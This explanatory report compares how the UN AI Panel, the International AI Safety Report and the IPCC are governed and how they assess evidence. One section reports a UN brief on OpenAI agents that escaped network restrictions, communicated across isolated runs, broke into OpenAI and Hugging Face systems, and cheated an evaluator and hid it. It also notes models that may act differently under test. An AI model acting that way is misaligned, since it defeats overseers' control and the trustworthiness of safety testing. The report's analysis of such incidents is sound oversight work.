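Anyone could apply to join the UN Panel. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General Guterres then sent the General Assembly a list of forty people to appoint.

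This procedure was a compromise. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries had wanted a channel for guiding the Panel, which richer countries opposed, and a bigger role for governments in nominating experts. In the end, governments could nominate experts and Guterres had to give those nominees "due consideration", but no government had a right to a seat.

No country could have more than two members. The forty members hold 37 nationalities, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight come from African countries, and nineteen are women. By nationality, the panel answers the complaint that developing countries made about the early IPCC, but nationality is only a rough guide to perspective, since some members from developing countries have built their careers at American or European universities. Because all forty terms end on the same day, the Assembly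 will have to reappoint some members if it wants continuity.

The older bodies rely more on governments. Governments and observer organisations nominate IPCC authors, and the IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists elected by the governments, makes the final choice. IPBES reserves at least 80 per cent of the places on its author teams for people nominated by governments. These rules give governments a stake in the result, but they also make it harder for a scientist to take part if her government finds her inconvenient.

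For the Safety Report, countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, while Bengio recruits the writers. This lets him assemble a team quickly, but outsiders have to trust his judgement and the breadth of his contacts. The two AI panels also share people. Besides Bengio, at least four members of the UN Panel (Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) contributed to the 2025 Safety Report. So did Gill, the UN's technology envoy, who now coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat. If both panels reach the same conclusion, governments should therefore not count it as two independent confirmations.

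### The American objection

The General Assembly had created the Panel without a vote. When Guterres's list came up for approval on 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* gives the result as 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

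The American delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. It also criticised the selection of members as opaque and warned against ceding authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In January 2026 Trump also ordered his government to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and IPBES, so the vote was part of a wider retreat from such bodies.

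The charge of overreach is weak when applied to the Panel today, because its members cannot issue rules and their mandate forbids them to recommend any. It makes more sense as a worry about what comes later. The Panel reports to the Global Dialogue, which feeds into the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, where governments could eventually negotiate something stronger. The complaint about selection also has some merit. The UN has published its criteria (expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender) but does not explain in its public account how three offices used them to choose forty people from 2,600.

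American opposition matters more here than for most UN bodies. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites an estimate that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. A hostile US government could discourage American laboratories from sharing evidence, but it cannot easily stop companies from using the findings. Several American developers have since signed the Paris Call without their government.

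Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel despite the vote, as do two members from China, Haitao Song and Jian Wang. All forty members serve in a personal capacity. The UN classes them as experts on mission, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. A member who wants to be independent can cite this promise if an official contacts her, but it does little to restrain a member whose career depends on the state. Ukraine cited a similar concern, the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, as a reason for abstaining.

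### Who pays and who runs the office

The UN Panel depends on donations. In the preliminary report, the secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund set up by eBay's founder, and says the Panel could not have done its work without them. The report does not give the size of each donation or the split between cash and services. At his June briefing, Bengio asked governments for more support, mainly so that members could meet in person again. They had met for three days in Madrid and more than 60 times online.

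Tucker and colleagues find the list of donors awkward for a panel that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries and large firms. They propose a pooled fund in which no government's money supports a particular product. The IPCC and IPBES both have such trust funds, which reduce any single donor's influence, but contributions are voluntary and a large donor can still leave. The UN Panel has only four named donors, so losing one would affect it more than it would the IPCC or IPBES.

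Britain hosts the Safety Report and supplies its secretariat through the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. This has given Bengio's team steady administrative help since 2023, but it also ties the project to one government's priorities, which can change. In February 2025, for example, ministers replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". The team has kept control of the content, but it would need another host if Britain stopped supporting the report.

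The UN Panel's secretariat was contentious from the start. UN agencies compete for AI work and for shrinking donations, and governments feared that whichever agency ran the Panel's office would use it to advance its own mandate. Oweke writes in his Council on Foreign Relations article that member states did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it and preferred to draw on a working group that spans the UN agencies.

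In practice, Gill's office coordinates the secretariat and handles fundraising, logistics and communications. The preliminary report lists 21 secretariat staff, nine of whom, including Gill, come from that office. Another nine, from UN bodies such as ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office, acted as rapporteurs. The other three, from the United Nations University, helped with editing and drafting. They answer to the Panel on content and to the university on administrative matters.

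The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the Panel's findings need no UN approval. Tucker and colleagues would like a clearer barrier, because Gill's office has its own policy mandate. Gill has publicly supported the risk-management framework that Guterres wants governments to adopt. There is no sign that he has steered the findings towards it, and the separate reporting line for the drafting staff is a sensible precaution. But nine people who work for the UN's main advocate of AI governance also organise the Panel's meetings, raise its money and publicise its results.

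### Who writes the rules

At the IPCC and IPBES, an assembly of all member governments adopts the rules on conflicts of interest, on decisions and on how authors prepare and approve reports. Governments could not agree on an equivalent for the UN Panel, so they passed a vague resolution. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the task of setting the rules fell to the Panel's own officers, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, who received no guidance.

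The members had to improvise their working arrangements. Each member ranked the seven working groups and joined the one where they had most to offer. Every group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it to schedule but had no extra say over the text. The members agreed unanimously that anyone could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. They also created a small editorial team, with at least one volunteer from each group, to make urgent decisions between the weekly meetings of the whole Panel.

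The report itself needed "broad consensus", which meant no member had to endorse every point. These working habits are sensible for forty strangers with four months to write a report, but they leave out what a formal code would normally contain. Tucker and colleagues noted in July that neither the report nor the documents on the Panel's organisation explain how members settle the content when they disagree, or what happens when a member has an interest in the outcome. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel would refine its procedures and might set up a way to consult outside experts.

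The arrangements of the four bodies compare as follows.

| | UN Panel | Safety Report | IPCC | IPBES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | The members, within a broad mandate | The chair and writers, within a scope that governments agreed | Governments, which approve each outline | Governments, after inviting requests |
| Nominations | Open call; governments may also put names forward | 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN, for the advisory panel only | Governments and observer organisations | Governments, with a minority from other organisations |
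| Final choice | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair, for the writers | An elected Bureau of scientists | An elected panel of experts |
| Money | Three governments and one private fund | Chiefly the British government | Voluntary trust fund, with help from parent UN agencies | Voluntary trust fund |
| Secretariat | UN digital office, with staff from other agencies | Britain's AI Security Institute | World Meteorological Organization, Geneva | Bonn, under the UN Environment Programme |
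| Rules of procedure | The Panel's own officers | Procedures that the British government published | All member governments | All member governments |

The UN Panel is unusual in that governments created it but barely supervise it. Its members can work faster because they do not have to wait for nearly 200 governments to agree on a procedure. But when critics object to a decision, the members cannot answer that governments approved the method in advance.

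### Conflicts of interest

Developers' own staff know best how they trained a model, which safeguards failed in testing and what the next version can do. University researchers often depend on the same firms for grants, computing time or access to models. A panel that barred everyone with such ties would have to judge the technology second-hand, while a panel that ignored the ties would invite accusations that the industry was assessing itself. The United Nations University (2025) advises panels to bring in private-sector knowledge in ways that preserve their integrity, but does not specify how.

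By the Council on Foreign Relations' count, large American technology firms employ four members of the UN Panel, a tenth of the total. Because the panel works by broad consensus, those four could not push through a conclusion that the rest rejected, but they might more easily soften one that the rest supported. The count leaves out members who work for technology firms in other countries and those who own shares or receive company grants, so the number with some financial tie to the industry could be considerably higher.

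Under UN rules, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The preliminary report contains no individual declarations, so outsiders cannot see what the members disclosed or what the UN did about it. Tucker and colleagues compare this with practice elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

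They recommend full publication, plus a standing committee that can require members to recuse themselves from discussions in which they have an interest. Publication alone would tell readers that a member works for Google or Meta, which they could already find online, but recusal could change the text. A company scientist might help write about AI in farming and answer technical questions about safety testing, but leave the room when colleagues decided how to describe the reliability of developers' own tests. The Panel's open-door policy currently lets an employee of a developer join any discussion about developers, though it also prevents the groups from working in isolation.

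The sharpest public criticism came from the British investigative newspaper Byline Times on 25 September 2026. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) alleges that the Panel has close ties to donors who also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" after the newspaper's investigation.

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, named the investor Jaan Tallinn and the foundation Open Philanthropy among its first donors. Both had also funded AI developers. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit laboratory. Both donors have also long paid for research into the dangers of AI, and LawZero presents itself as an alternative to the way the big companies build their systems. A shared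 donor is a good reason to ask for a full declaration, but it is poor evidence that anyone slanted a finding. It also does not show which way a slant would go, since such donors could as easily want a panel to stress catastrophic risk as to protect their investments.

The UN's published answer to such concerns is that members serve as individuals, disclose their interests and make up their own minds. Disclosure rules exist because some members will have interests, so acknowledging conflicts is not the same as admitting that they changed the report. Ressa addressed the wider charge in June, three months before the article, when she told the Assembly that the members had felt the pull of governments and of a field that industry largely funds, and that they had "held the line". Readers cannot check that while the members' declarations of interests stay private.

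Critics with no ties at all are also hard to find. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published her group's article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both ties in short notes, so readers can decide how much they matter. The Panel could do the same for each of its forty members with almost no effort.

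A panel could also draw on companies' knowledge while limiting their influence. Bengio's team let AI companies comment on drafts of the Safety Report, but the writers kept the final say. The ozone treaty's technical panels go further and seat industry engineers as members. Executives also have a separate forum at the UN. Common Dreams reported in July 2026 that ITU was convening an AI for Good Global Commission, with Salesforce's chief executive as co-chair and Amazon's among the members. Company leaders can argue their case there, which weakens the argument for giving them influence over a scientific assessment. Who should explain the inner workings of a new model to the scientists remains an open question.

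### Other ways to build a panel

Researchers had suggested several designs for a panel before the General Assembly chose one. The designs differ mainly on how close a panel should be to governments and whether one body can do all the work.

Lewis Ho, Bengio and nine others proposed a Commission on Frontier AI in their 2023 paper *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. It would be an intergovernmental body like the IPCC, but with a narrower subject, and would seek expert agreement on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems and on how to manage them. A separate organisation would set safety standards and help countries apply them, so the commission's experts would not have to defend rules as well as findings. Governments that belong to the commission would also find it harder to dismiss its conclusions.

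The objections to the commission are mostly about time and politics. An intergovernmental body needs a founding agreement, elected officers and rules that every member accepts, so the models it studies may be out of use by the time it reports. Research on the risks of advanced AI was also limited in 2023, as Ho and colleagues recognised, so the commission might have had little to agree on. The United States has left the IPCC and would be unlikely to join a similar body for AI.

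In a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues suggested dividing the work. The UN would lead a broad, inclusive assessment of AI, while a smaller group of independent scientists would continue a report on the risks of advanced systems. The UN can offer almost every country a seat, but it works slowly and under political pressure. A small scientific team can work quickly and in depth, though most countries will have had little part in its work.

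The world now has roughly this arrangement, although nobody formally agreed on it, and the boundary between the two bodies has blurred. If Tucker and colleagues are right about where the UN Panel puts its emphasis, its first report covers much of the same ground as the Safety Report. One of the Panel's co-chairs also leads the Safety Report. Duplication wastes the time of scarce experts, and a company that dislikes one report may look for more favourable wording in the other. But if Britain stopped hosting the Safety Report, or the General Assembly let the UN Panel lapse after the 2027 review, governments would still have the other one.

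Bommasani's plan for NeurIPS would take the job of forming a consensus away from governments. He would leave the Safety Report to collect and summarise evidence, while the conference tried three low-cost experiments: a standing working group, a special track for policy papers, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after. He would start with technical disputes that hold up policy, such as which safety tests to trust, or whether the amount of computing used to train a model is a good way to decide which models need extra scrutiny.

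This is the only one of the proposals that involves asking thousands of researchers what they think, and developers would find it hard to claim that NeurIPS does not understand their systems. But the conference depends on industry, so moving the work there would worsen the conflict-of-interest problem. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this with rules like those it uses for reviewing papers, but those rules deal with reviewers who know an author, not with a whole field's dependence on a few employers. He also warns that parallel efforts can split a consensus, which is an argument against dividing the work as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues suggested.

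A fourth design would let governments comment on the science without editing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a committee of experts write the annual report and that an advisory council, added for political legitimacy, review it. The council could add footnotes but not rewrite the text. Working groups would publish shorter reports twice a year, first as preliminary drafts. Footnotes would let a dissatisfied government record its objection publicly, but if they accumulated over time, readers might mistake political objections for scientific doubt. Even so, the proposal would have met part of what developing countries asked for in 2025, while limiting the scientists' independence less than an IPCC-style assembly would. The Panel's officers could still borrow from it when they write their rules.

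## How a panel turns studies into findings

The members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published their first findings before most of the Panel's rules had been written. Their July report cites "one study" for the claim that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, the members add, AI agents (programs that can plan and carry out a task with little supervision) will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

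The study comes from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI agents. For each model they estimate the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This is the model's *time horizon*. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D months, then after t months it is

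h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D), which gives D = t ÷ log₂(h(t)/h₀).

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. That is about 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. METR fits a line through many models because any two could mislead. Progress from five-hour tasks to forty-hour ones, a full working week, takes three doublings, which means twelve months if the horizon doubles every four months and twenty-one if it doubles every seven.

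### From a question to a reviewed draft

Governments approved the outline of the IPCC's 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change in September 2017, almost four years before the volume came out. The AI panels can change their scope much faster. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second full edition of the Safety Report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the first edition had covered, so that their work would complement the UN Panel's.

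Next, the authors search the literature. The 2021 IPCC volume cites more than 14,000 publications. For the doubling time, the main difficulty is recognizing how few independent sources there are. The UN Panel's reference list includes METR's study twice, as a web post from March 2025 and as a later conference paper by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. The Panel's chart of the trend comes from Epoch AI, a research group that also used METR's numbers. A reader could easily count these as three independent sources, although they all rely on the same set of measurements.

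The same chart includes separate evidence from Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines roughly 40 tests of AI models. The index rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. This supports the idea that progress has sped up, but the index doesn't measure how many hours of work an agent can do.

The three bodies differ most in outside review. The IPCC sends a first draft to experts and a second to experts and governments. Anyone with relevant expertise can register as a reviewer. The 2021 volume drew 78,007 comments. The IPCC publishes the comments with the authors' replies, so outsiders can see which objections the authors rejected and why.

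The Safety Report's writers show early drafts to outside specialists. They then send a consolidated draft to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to about thirty civil-society organisations and eighteen companies. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which have an interest in how the report describes their models. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate" and keep full discretion over the text.

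The UN Panel said it would consult external experts more widely after its preliminary report. When the report came out, Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that the realities it described were now "independently verified", according to the United Nations. That is too strong, because the members, though independent, summarised published research and did not check METR's measurements.

A good reviewer would have asked what period and success rate the doubling sentence referred to. Bengio's team was more careful about the success rate, writing in February that agents could *reliably* complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR's headline time horizons were by then several hours long. The figures are compatible because a model that succeeds half the time on long tasks may be reliable only on much shorter ones. A manager deciding whether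 to leave an agent unsupervised needs the figure for reliable completion.

### The IPCC's two scales

IPCC authors have to say how sure they are of their findings, and since 2010 they have all used the same two scales. One measures *confidence* in a finding. The authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate the agreement between studies and experts as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings, without a formula, into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence, limited evidence with low agreement gives the least, and the authors debate the combinations in between.

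The other scale measures *likelihood*, the probability that something has happened or will happen. Its main terms are virtually certain (99–100 per cent), very likely (90–100), likely (66–100), about as likely as not (33–66), unlikely (0–33), very unlikely (0–10) and exceptionally unlikely (0–1). The IPCC needs both scales because confidence and likelihood can differ. For example, someone who has examined a coin can have very high confidence that it is about as likely as not to land heads. When the IPCC states a likelihood without a confidence level, its confidence is high or very high.

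Fixed terms for probability stop two chapters from using "likely" to mean different things, but readers don't always interpret the terms as intended. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested IPCC sentences on members of the public in 24 countries. People interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC meant, and printing the numbers beside the words reduced the error.

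The likelihood scale would be harder to use for many AI risks. Climate scientists can run a model many times and count the outcomes. Nuclear engineers break an accident into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the nuclear method works when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system. The paper drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model such risks. A panel that called an AI catastrophe "unlikely" in the IPCC's sense would be claiming more precision than the field has, but it can still rate its confidence in narrower claims.

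### A rating for the doubling time

The ratings below are illustrative. Neither the IPCC nor the UN Panel has issued them, and other assessors could reasonably choose different ones. The Panel's short passage is easier to judge one claim at a time, so the ratings cover each claim separately, along with one that readers might infer from the passage.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence (illustrative) |
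|---|---|---|---|
| Leading systems can complete much longer software tasks than in 2019 | Robust | High | Very high |
| The time horizon has doubled every four to seven months | Medium: many models, but one main set of tasks | Medium: the rate depends on the period | Medium |
| The trend will continue until agents can do week-long tasks | Limited | Low | Low |
| AI is improving equally fast at work outside software | Limited | Low | Low |

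The range in the second row mostly reflects the choice of starting date rather than a margin of error. METR's January table gave a doubling time of about 196 days (six and a half months) for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut removes about a third of one doubling, so it slows the trend only slightly.

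The newest estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, calculated 4.2 months for the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, gave roughly four months. These are largely new analyses of METR's data, so they show that analysts agree on how to interpret the measurements but add little independent confirmation.

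METR warned in May that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. A careful assessor would therefore write that the time horizon has recently doubled about every four months (medium confidence), and that nobody can yet measure whether the newest models have kept up that pace.

### Approval, dissent and correction

Governments *accept* the chapters of an IPCC report as a whole, but they *approve* the summary for policymakers line by line. Delegates discuss each sentence until no government objects. The scientists who wrote the chapters attend and can refuse a change that contradicts the evidence.

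Government approval gives the summary unusual authority. Once governments have agreed to a sentence, even those that depend on oil exports can hardly call it propaganda at the next climate negotiation. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) tracked the edits and found that government review and approval generally made the summaries longer.

Some edits remove substance. In Berlin in April 2014, governments took charts that grouped countries' emissions by income out of the IPCC's summary for policymakers, because the groupings might have influenced talks about who should cut emissions most. They also removed much of the passage on international cooperation, and Robert Stavins, who had co-led the underlying chapter, complained publicly. The material stayed in the full report, which few ministers read. An AI panel with the same procedure would have to negotiate its statements about computing power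 and market concentration with the countries that are home to most of the computing power and the dominant companies.

Neither AI panel asks governments to approve its findings. The Safety Report's advisory panel gave "technical feedback only". Bengio has final responsibility for the report, although it does not necessarily represent all of his views or those of any other contributor. Governments cannot delete findings, but they have not accepted them either, so any government can later disown the report with little consequence.

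The UN Panel's rule of broad consensus also prevents a single member from blocking a sentence, but readers cannot tell a finding that all forty members support from one that ten of them dislike. The IPCC reaches agreement through discussion rather than votes. Bommasani notes that its authors may describe competing interpretations when they cannot agree. The UN Panel could do the same, or print the number of members who support each main finding.

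How a panel handles conflicting studies matters just as much. The preliminary report cites American data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, and Danish data showing almost no effect. The members present the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. Institutions may explain the difference, but so may the studies' different methods and samples. On the IPCC's scale, the institutional explanation would deserve a lower rating than either result.

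The last step is to correct and update the report. The IPCC adopted a protocol for handling alleged errors after its mistake about Himalayan glaciers. The UN Panel has promised to update its preliminary report during the year. Updates suit figures like the doubling time, which can be correct when published and later go out of date.

### Whether consensus understates danger

If a statement needs wide agreement, its authors may settle for the mildest version everyone can accept. Critics have accused the IPCC of this for years, most famously over sea level.

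In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. Its 2001 report had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres. The new range left out the possibility that the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would flow into the sea much faster, so its lower maximum did not show that the worst case had improved. Satellites had begun to show some glaciers speeding up, and existing models could not explain it. The IPCC said in the summary that it had omitted this effect and that larger rises were possible, but the range was much easier to quote than the caveat.

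Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that year that the pursuit of consensus had kept the least understood danger out of the headline figures. They wanted the IPCC to give as much attention to what its models left out as to the range on which its authors agreed. In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Oppenheimer and two colleagues reviewed studies that compared earlier projections with later observations and concluded that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". Sea level, for example, rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate had been under 2. Brysse and her colleagues blamed the norms of science more than political pressure. Researchers admire restraint, and one who raises a false alarm loses more standing than one who is too cautious.

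Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the group that produced the 2007 volume, and several of its authors replied that they had stated the omission openly and had given no upper limit because the science did not support one. The report also noted that the 2001 report would have given a similar range if it had treated uncertainty the same way.

Other evidence counts against a general bias. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 published projections of global temperature from 1970 onwards and found that 14 matched the observed warming once they allowed for differences in actual emissions and other influences on the climate. Brysse and her colleagues had chosen striking cases rather than a random sample, and acknowledged that assessments sometimes overstate a danger, as the IPCC did with the Himalayan glaciers.

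Dramatic studies aren't always right either. In 2016 two researchers calculated that Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100, partly through the collapse of tall ice cliffs. In 2019 Tamsin Edwards and colleagues showed that past ice loss could be explained without such collapses. Without them, even the high-end projections stayed below 43 centimetres.

The critics were right about the IPCC's treatment of ice sheets in 2007, but they have not shown that consensus makes every finding too mild. The IPCC's later practice is a sensible answer to both sides. In 2021 it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions, and stated separately, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. A coastal engineer can plan for the likely range and check whether the sea wall could be raised if the higher rise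 occurred.

Critics of the UN Panel on AI make the opposite complaint, that it dwells too much on catastrophe. Its brief on AI agents reports that some experts find human extinction plausible, that others dismiss it, and that there is "no reliable estimate" of its likelihood. This is accurate but not very useful. A version closer to the IPCC's would set out what each group expects to happen, what evidence it relies on, and what observation would change its mind.

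### Speed and the brief on AI agents

A panel on the IPCC's schedule could not keep up with AI. If governments had approved the outline of an AI report in September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the report had then taken as long as the IPCC's 2021 climate volume, it would have appeared in August 2026.

Speed matters because of what both AI panels call the *evidence dilemma*: waiting for firm proof can be dangerous, but governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work. A simple calculation shows when a rough early finding is good enough. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise happens with probability p. On average, the precaution is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, or p is greater than C/L. If it costs one million euros and prevents a loss of 100 million, it is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 1 per cent.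 If experts' estimates range from 5 to 30 per cent, settling their disagreement would not change the decision. If the estimates range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, more research could change it. A panel can stay within its mandate by supplying the range of p and leaving the values of C and L to governments.

The Safety Report's team publishes some findings sooner by issuing short updates on narrower subjects. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management. These updates may not have gone through all the review stages used for the full editions.

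The UN Panel moved faster still with its first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026, about an incident at OpenAI. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions between May and July, communicated across runs meant to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

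The members relied on METR's investigation, wider research and disclosures by the two companies. Their brief was highly salient because the Panel finished it less than four weeks after METR published its findings on 26 August, in time for the gathering of world leaders in New York.

The Panel labelled the brief an "advance unedited version", which at the UN usually means that editors have not yet edited the language. The label does not by itself indicate weak science. The Panel will post revised versions on the same web page and list the earlier ones, so readers can see what has changed. But four weeks is little time for outside review, and the published criticism suggests what reviewers might have raised.

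*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the Panel treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical failure of the model. The brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and do not imply a humanlike mind, but the critics object that it then says agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group. They would also have given more weight to the companies' legal liability.

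Part of this criticism is unfair. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. The brief itself lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The objection to the language is stronger. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was more about learning how the test was scored than stealing the answers. An outside reader could have pointed out before publication that "cheating" blurs that distinction.

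Publicity can also overstate a finding. The Panel's web page says that the brief makes no recommendations and only reviews options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. But the Global Issues headline said the Panel was calling for stronger safeguards, which is close to what one member, Qinghua Lu, said in the press release. Members may speak for themselves, but a panel that must not prescribe policy should clearly distinguish its findings from members' opinions.

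### When the evidence sits inside companies

The Panel could write about the OpenAI incident because the companies disclosed it and METR's investigators examined it. A panel usually has much less information. The July report warns that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share.

A panel can still draw some firm conclusions from companies' own reports. If a company admits that its AI agents broke out of a test, that is good evidence that breakouts can happen, because the company had strong reasons to keep quiet. But the admission is poor evidence of how often they happen, since outsiders would also need to know how many comparable runs took place, including the uneventful ones.

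Suppose a developer shows a panel the complete records of n independent runs with no breakouts. If the true rate of breakouts is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the panel could say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If the developer reports that it saw no breakouts but does not give the number of runs, the panel cannot set an upper limit on the rate.

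Even full records would not always be enough. The calculation is valid only if each run is independent, but the agents at OpenAI communicated across runs. Models must also behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and the Panel reports that some models may recognise a test and that their results may then be misleading. One possible check is a program that scans a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Independent evaluators can use it on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than most now have. Anyone can inspect an openly released model, but its developer cannot see how people use it after downloading it.

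Comparisons between companies are weaker still, because each developer chooses its own tests. A firm that looks hard for problems and publishes them can appear more dangerous than one that barely looks. According to the brief, no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. That is a reason to pool reports, but the UN Panel has no power to demand them. It can at least state in each finding who ran the test, how many runs there were and whether anyone outside the company saw the raw results.

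## How findings become practices for developers and deployers

A developer that reads a sound finding about AI agents escaping from tests still has to decide what to change. The UN Panel may not be allowed to advise it, because the UN General Assembly wants the Panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive". If that restriction covers advice to companies as well as governments, someone else will have to write the practices.

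### What the mandate rules out

Paragraph 1(a) of UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 requires the scientific panel's summary report to be "non-prescriptive", and does not limit this to advice for governments. The panel's members describe their mandate slightly differently in their July report, as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Under that wording, they could not tell a government to license AI models, but they could perhaps tell a developer to keep logs. However, they are bound by the Assembly's wording, which is broader. The Assembly also described their job as synthesising and analysing existing research, and gave them no other kind of publication for recommendations. They are therefore probably barred from advising companies directly.

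Panel members can still say what works for a particular aim. For example, they could say that a developer that wants to find hidden flaws will find more of them if outsiders also test the model. Evidence could show that claim to be false, and a reader who doesn't share the aim can ignore it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took roughly this approach in September, when its brief on AI agents offered options instead of recommendations. In July, its members had gone a little further, writing that the unit of evaluation "must be the deployed system", which reads like an instruction to testers. Journalists can go further still. Business Standard's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly* interpreted the July report as arguing that AI should move towards independent third-party assessment, as in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

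Governments could also give the Panel a wider role. Its members wrote in July that they are ready to take on new tasks from member states, and the Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms of reference in 2027. But climate, ozone and radiation scientists have helped produce detailed instructions without one body having to do everything.

### Counting greenhouse gases

IPCC authors may not prescribe policy either, yet one IPCC group has written instructions that most of the world's governments now use. The Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories, which dates from 1998, writes the methods by which countries calculate their emissions. The simplest method is a multiplication:

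emissions = activity × emission factor.

If a country has two million dairy cows and each gives off 50 kilograms of methane a year, it reports 100,000 tonnes of methane from its dairy herd.

Some countries have much better data on their cattle than others, so the guidelines offer three tiers of methods. The lowest tier uses an emission factor from an IPCC table, the middle tier uses a factor that reflects the country's own breeds and feed, and the highest uses detailed models or direct measurements. Countries should reserve the higher tiers for their *key categories*, the largest sources, which together make up 95 per cent of total emissions.

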